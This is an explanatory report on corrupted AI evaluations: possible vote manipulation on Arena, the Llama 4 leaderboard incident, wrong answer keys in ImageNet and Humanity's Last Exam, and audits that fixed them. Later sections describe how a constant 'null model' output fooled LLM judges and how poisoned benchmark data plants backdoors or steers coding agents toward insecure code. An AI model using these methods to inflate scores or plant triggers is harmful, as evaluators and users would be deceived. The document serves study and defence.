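Before researchers published these attacks, Arena already had bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, according to Huang, Nasr and colleagues. They reported in January 2025 that the developers were adding logins and more tests for bots. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time, had published its method for identifying anomalous users, so outsiders can check it, though attackers can study it too.

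Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dates from April 2026 and mostly concerns the models. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, and lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. The policy doesn't describe any checks on voters, so outsiders can't tell from it how well Arena's current checks work.

There is no confirmed case of someone changing the live ranking with false votes. In the January 2025 paper, the platform stated that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, which doesn't rule out attempts it failed to detect. A user in an archived Reddit discussion claimed to have manipulated the ranking. The commenter gwern pointed out that the platform's reply promised a test showing that such attacks fail, but didn't say that it had detected this one.

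In the best-documented incident, Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 model to the Arena leaderboard in 2025, and it reached second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had tuned this version to appeal to voters, and that users found the public release noticeably different. Arena now requires companies that list a model before its release to confirm in writing that they will release the identical model. The incident involved no false votes. The voters may have sincerely preferred the experimental model's answers, but they were judging a model that the public couldn't use.

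Replaying old votes reliably shows how the ranking formula would respond to a known set of false votes. It can't show whether an attacker could get those votes past the live site's checks, which the researchers avoided testing so as not to corrupt the real ranking. It also can't show how many false votes the site already has, because the simulations treat every historical vote as genuine. If someone had used false votes to promote a model before the data were released, its inflated rank would be part of the baseline. Arena could test its checks by letting outside researchers attack a private copy of the site with all its current filters switched on.

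## Audits and tests of corrupted evaluation datasets

Arena has no answer key against which to check a vote. Most other tests of AI models do have one, so an auditor can find and correct wrong entries in them.

### What can go wrong with a test

An evaluation dataset's answer key may be wrong because its author made a mistake or wanted to mislead. A question may be ambiguous or rest on a false premise. If the questions and answers leak into a model's training data, the model can recall the answers instead of working them out. If another AI model marks the answers, someone can write outputs that fool it.

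A question that models fail may still be fair. Test authors often look for questions that current models get wrong, known as adversarial items, and these are fair if the answer key is right. But models' answers also don't match the key when the key is wrong, so someone has to solve the question to find out whether the key is right.

Leaked test items raise a model's score only if it was trained on them. If a model can answer a fraction *a* of the questions correctly without the leak and has memorised the answers to a random fraction λ of them, its measured accuracy is *a* + λ(1 − *a*), which is 64% when *a* is 60% and λ is 10%. Deleting exact copies of the test from the training data may not fully prevent this inflation. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, cite earlier work in which rephrased or translated test questions also inflated scores,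 and rephrased ones could escape filters that look for overlapping text.

Keeping a test private makes leaks less likely but prevents outsiders from checking the answer key. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps most of the questions in its FrontierMath test hidden. According to Wu and colleagues, Epoch AI's own review found errors in some of the questions, and the group then updated them.

### How far wrong keys move a score

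Suppose a share ε of the keys is wrong. On those questions, let r be the share that a model really answers correctly, and m the share where its answer happens to match the wrong key. Then

measured accuracy − true accuracy = ε(m − r)

Both r and m lie between 0 and 1, so wrong answer keys can change the score by at most ε. The same limit applies to false answers when a survey reports the share of respondents whose answers are above a threshold.

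Most wrong keys lower scores, because a model gets credit only if it gives the same wrong answer as the key, and a question usually has many wrong answers. If a model never matches a wrong key, and wrong keys are equally common among the questions it can and can't answer, its score is (1 − ε) times its true accuracy, where ε is the share of questions with wrong keys. Wrong keys therefore lower scores by more as models improve. With ε at 5%, a model with a true accuracy of 10% loses half a percentage point, while one at 80% loses four points.

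Errors of this kind shrink the gap between two models but rarely reverse it. Errors that favour one model are much worse. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 50 wrong keys. Model A really answers 800 questions correctly and model B 780. In the unfavourable case, A answers 40 of the 50 miskeyed questions correctly and never matches the key. B answers only 15 of them correctly but gives the same wrong answer as the key on another 30:

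| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| Measured, errors spread evenly | 76.0% | 74.1% |
| Measured, errors that favour B | 76.0% | 79.5% |

This could happen if B, or a closely related model, helped write the key, or if B learned from data with the same mistakes. If no model matches a wrong key, two models can swap ranks only if their true scores differ by less than ε. If models match wrong keys, a true gap of up to 2ε can disappear, because one model can lose ε while the other gains ε.

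An auditor who only wants to know which of two models is better needs to check only the questions they answered differently. Where both gave the same answer, correcting the answer key changes both scores equally, so the gap between them stays the same.

### Label errors in older test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They used a model's predictions to flag examples whose labels were probably wrong, then showed flagged examples to five online workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a set of quick sketches.

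Workers checked only the images a model had flagged in ImageNet, a standard photo collection, and confirmed errors in 2,916 of its 50,000 test images, or 6%. This was an underestimate. When experts examined a sample of the unflagged images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which brings the total closer to 20%.

Correcting or removing the wrong labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. But on the images whose labels were corrected, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large model, fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned the labellers' systematic mistakes, and so matched the wrong labels more often.

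Some of this reversal is arithmetic, because a model that matches the wrong label on an image can't also match the corrected one. The method may also have contributed, because a ResNet-50 model flagged the ImageNet errors and suggested the corrections. The set therefore contains mistakes that this kind of model could detect, and images that NASNet would have got right and ResNet-50 wrong were less likely to be included.

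These images made up only 2.9% of the test, too few to affect the overall ranking much. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the share rose to about 9%, the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Someone choosing a model for a messier dataset could easily pick the worse one.

### How Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 difficult questions, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. A question went on to human review only if leading AI models failed it.

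That filter lets through questions with wrong answer keys as well as hard questions. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 of the questions. If 3% of the attempts had wrong keys and the models almost never matched them, about 2,100 questions with wrong keys would have passed the filter, or 16% of the 13,000. The prizes also gave people a reason to submit questions that only looked hard, although nothing suggests that contributors did this on purpose.

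Human review should have removed many of these errors, but reviewers could skip checking a solution if it would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). The organisers wanted graduate-level questions whose solutions take longer than that to check.

The organisers also paid members of the public to report errors. In April 2025 they removed the questions that people had correctly reported, along with some that were easy to answer with a web search, and replaced some of them. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* notes that models' scores stayed about the same.

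### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Many errors remained after that repair. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 chemistry and biology questions that didn't need an image. It used one of its agents and independent experts to compare each answer with published research. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, the literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

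Conflict with published papers is a good reason to re-examine an answer key but doesn't prove it wrong, because papers contain errors too. The 29% figure also can't be applied to the whole test. Biology, medicine and chemistry supply about 18% of HLE's questions, so if 29% of those keys were wrong and all the others were right, about 5% of the full test would be affected.

The makers responded in September 2025 with their own audit, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. Counting an answer as disputed if even one expert disagreed raised the 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the difference between the two audits may therefore come from how much disagreement each required to count an error. Phan and colleagues also acknowledged that a question isn't necessarily good because AI models get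 it wrong, and planned a version of the test that they would keep revising.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two groups of experts then independently proposed repairs to faulty questions, and a final panel chose between the repairs or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689, more than a quarter of the test, remained uncertain.

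One computer science question had a wrong answer key with a plausible explanation. The question concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects it, and asked how often the larger model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The answer in the key was less than 100% of the time, because different chip operations produce slightly different numbers. The experts changed the key because the answer is exactly 100% in theory, and they could do this without knowing whether the question's author was confused, joking or trying to win a prize.

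Zhai and colleagues then tested leading models on the questions that didn't need an image. The changed questions here are those where the experts had altered the question or the answer, rather than only the explanation:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
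| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The ranking on the whole test stayed the same, apart from a tie that the revision broke. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. The errors had lowered some models' scores more than others, since DeepSeek gained 11.5 points on the whole test and Gemini only 7.8. That 3.7-point difference could have reversed the order of two models whose scores were closer than that.

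Most models' gain on the whole test is about 26% of their gain on the changed questions, which implies that about a quarter of the questions were changed. That share is larger than the 15.4% of answers that the makers' experts disputed, partly because Zhai and colleagues also fixed the wording and notation of questions whose answers were correct.

The revised scores may be somewhat too high because the reviewers saw the AI models' answers. If they leaned towards those answers when unsure, the new keys would agree with the models too often. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, so it had an interest in the result. But Qwen3-Max gained less from the revision than four of the other six models, so there is no sign that the new keys favoured it.

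Zhai and colleagues also found that models tended to be confident when the answer key or question was faulty. An error in the key can therefore make a model look overconfident as well as inaccurate. Auditors can save effort by starting with the questions where several models were marked wrong despite high confidence.

A tester could also use only the 668 questions that Zhai and colleagues accepted unchanged. At a score of 50%, the standard error would be about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for 2,500 questions. Revising the faulty questions raised scores on the whole test by about 8 to 12 points, so the loss of precision from leaving them out is small by comparison.

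### Fooling an automated judge

Open-ended tasks, such as writing a letter, have no answer key, so many benchmarks use a language model to judge the answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a "null model" could win on these benchmarks. Their null model gave the same output to every prompt and never addressed the task, like a fraudulent survey respondent who types 7 in every box.

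On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. Outputs that simply praised themselves or asked for a high mark won less than 1% of the time. Zheng and colleagues then wrote an output that imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions, so that the judge misread which text it was supposed to compare. After an automated search for an even more effective version, the null model beat the best genuine models on all three benchmarks:

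| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified genuine model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The search used public prompts from another dataset, so keeping the test prompts secret would not have prevented the attack. AlpacaEval adjusts win rates for length because judges tend to favour long answers. This safeguard helped the attack, raising the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%, because the model's output was short.

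Collecting more prompts wouldn't correct the false score, because it doesn't come from random error. A person who read a few of the outputs would notice immediately that the model gives every prompt the same answer, and a program could easily reject such a model. Zheng and colleagues warn that a determined cheat could use a language model to write less obvious cheating answers. Their main results depend on the exact layout of the judge's instructions and on the judge itself, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. Newer judges may resist the same text, but a benchmark's operators would have to test them with new attacks to find out.

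HLE also uses a language model for marking, but the marker has the correct answer and only decides whether the model's answer is equivalent. Zheng and colleagues didn't test attacks on this kind of marking. It probably leaves less room for manipulation, though a cheat could still try to confuse the marker.

### Poisoned benchmarks

Someone who publishes a benchmark can also use it to influence the models that developers train. Wu and colleagues studied this threat in October 2026. Developers want high scores, so they often train on the practice questions that come with a benchmark, or on other datasets expected to improve results. Some also train on the test questions, by accident or on purpose. An attacker can plant a backdoor in any of this data, and developers have a reason to use the data because it improves their scores.

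The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on data for three tasks. In one task, the model classified social media posts as positive or negative, and the attacker aimed to make it label every post about AI as negative. The attacker poisoned between 2% and 10% of the examples, depending on the task. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and type of attack, and the model gave the output the attacker wanted on 82% to 100% of new inputs that should trigger it.

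In some of the tests, the developer had a language model write new examples based on the poisoned test questions, deleted those that closely resembled the originals, and trained on the rest. The attack still worked at least 90% of the time. Such filters detect copied questions, so there is no particular reason to expect them to catch a pattern that survives rewriting.

On two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues measured the rise in scores against the same model before any extra training, so almost any relevant training data could have raised the score. A developer who compared the poisoned data with a clean alternative might have chosen the clean one. The attacks that poison only the test set also require the developer to train on test questions or material derived from them, which careful developers try to avoid.

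Wu and colleagues also describe an attack by Roesner and Kohno (2026) that requires no model training. Developers of coding agents adjust the instructions and software around a model until it does well on a benchmark. Roesner and Kohno used a poisoned benchmark to steer these adjustments so that the agent wrote insecure code. Correcting the benchmark afterwards would not repair an agent or model already influenced by it.

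### Why a test is easier to repair than a survey

The three kinds of data differ in who can corrupt them and in what an analyst can do about it:

| | Survey answers | Preference labels | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check the truth later? | Events can test some forecasts, but not whether the respondent believed them | Only whether the rater is consistent | Usually, by solving the question again |
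| Does one person supply many entries? | Rarely, if each person has a private link | Often, up to thousands | Sometimes, and whoever publishes the test controls every key |
| What can an attacker gain? | A more useful headline or policy | A model that favours their views or product | A prize, a higher score or a backdoor |
| Which estimators help? | Medians, trimmed means and ranges for an assumed ε | Rater weights, corrections for flipped labels and trimming | Accuracy on checked items, with a margin of ε for the rest |
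| What does repair cost? | A new survey | New ratings, and retraining if a model has used the old ones | Expert time for each item, then cheap rescoring |

Checking a whole test can still take a long time. Northcutt and colleagues' experts spent an average of 67 seconds per ImageNet label. At that rate, having two experts check each of the 50,000 images would take about 1,900 hours in total. The online workers spent about 5 seconds on each flagged image, or roughly 38 hours in total with five workers per image, but this faster check missed most of the errors. Graduate-level questions take far longer to check, and experts may still not agree, as with the 689 uncertain questions in HLE.

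An auditor who doubts a question's answer key can solve the question independently. If several experts separately reach the same answer, that is strong evidence of whether the key is correct, whatever its author knew or intended. This work only has to be done once, because the tester can then use the verified answer to rescore every model whose answers are still on file.

Similar checks don't work for private beliefs. If a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 100%, we can't tell from other experts' answers whether the researcher believes it, and asking again only produces another report from the same person.

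Preferences are just as private, but a developer who wants to learn what people in general like may not need to know what any particular rater preferred. The developer can discard a suspicious rater's labels and ask new people to judge the same pairs, and a survey team can likewise recruit new respondents. In both cases, nobody can check the new answers against an answer key.
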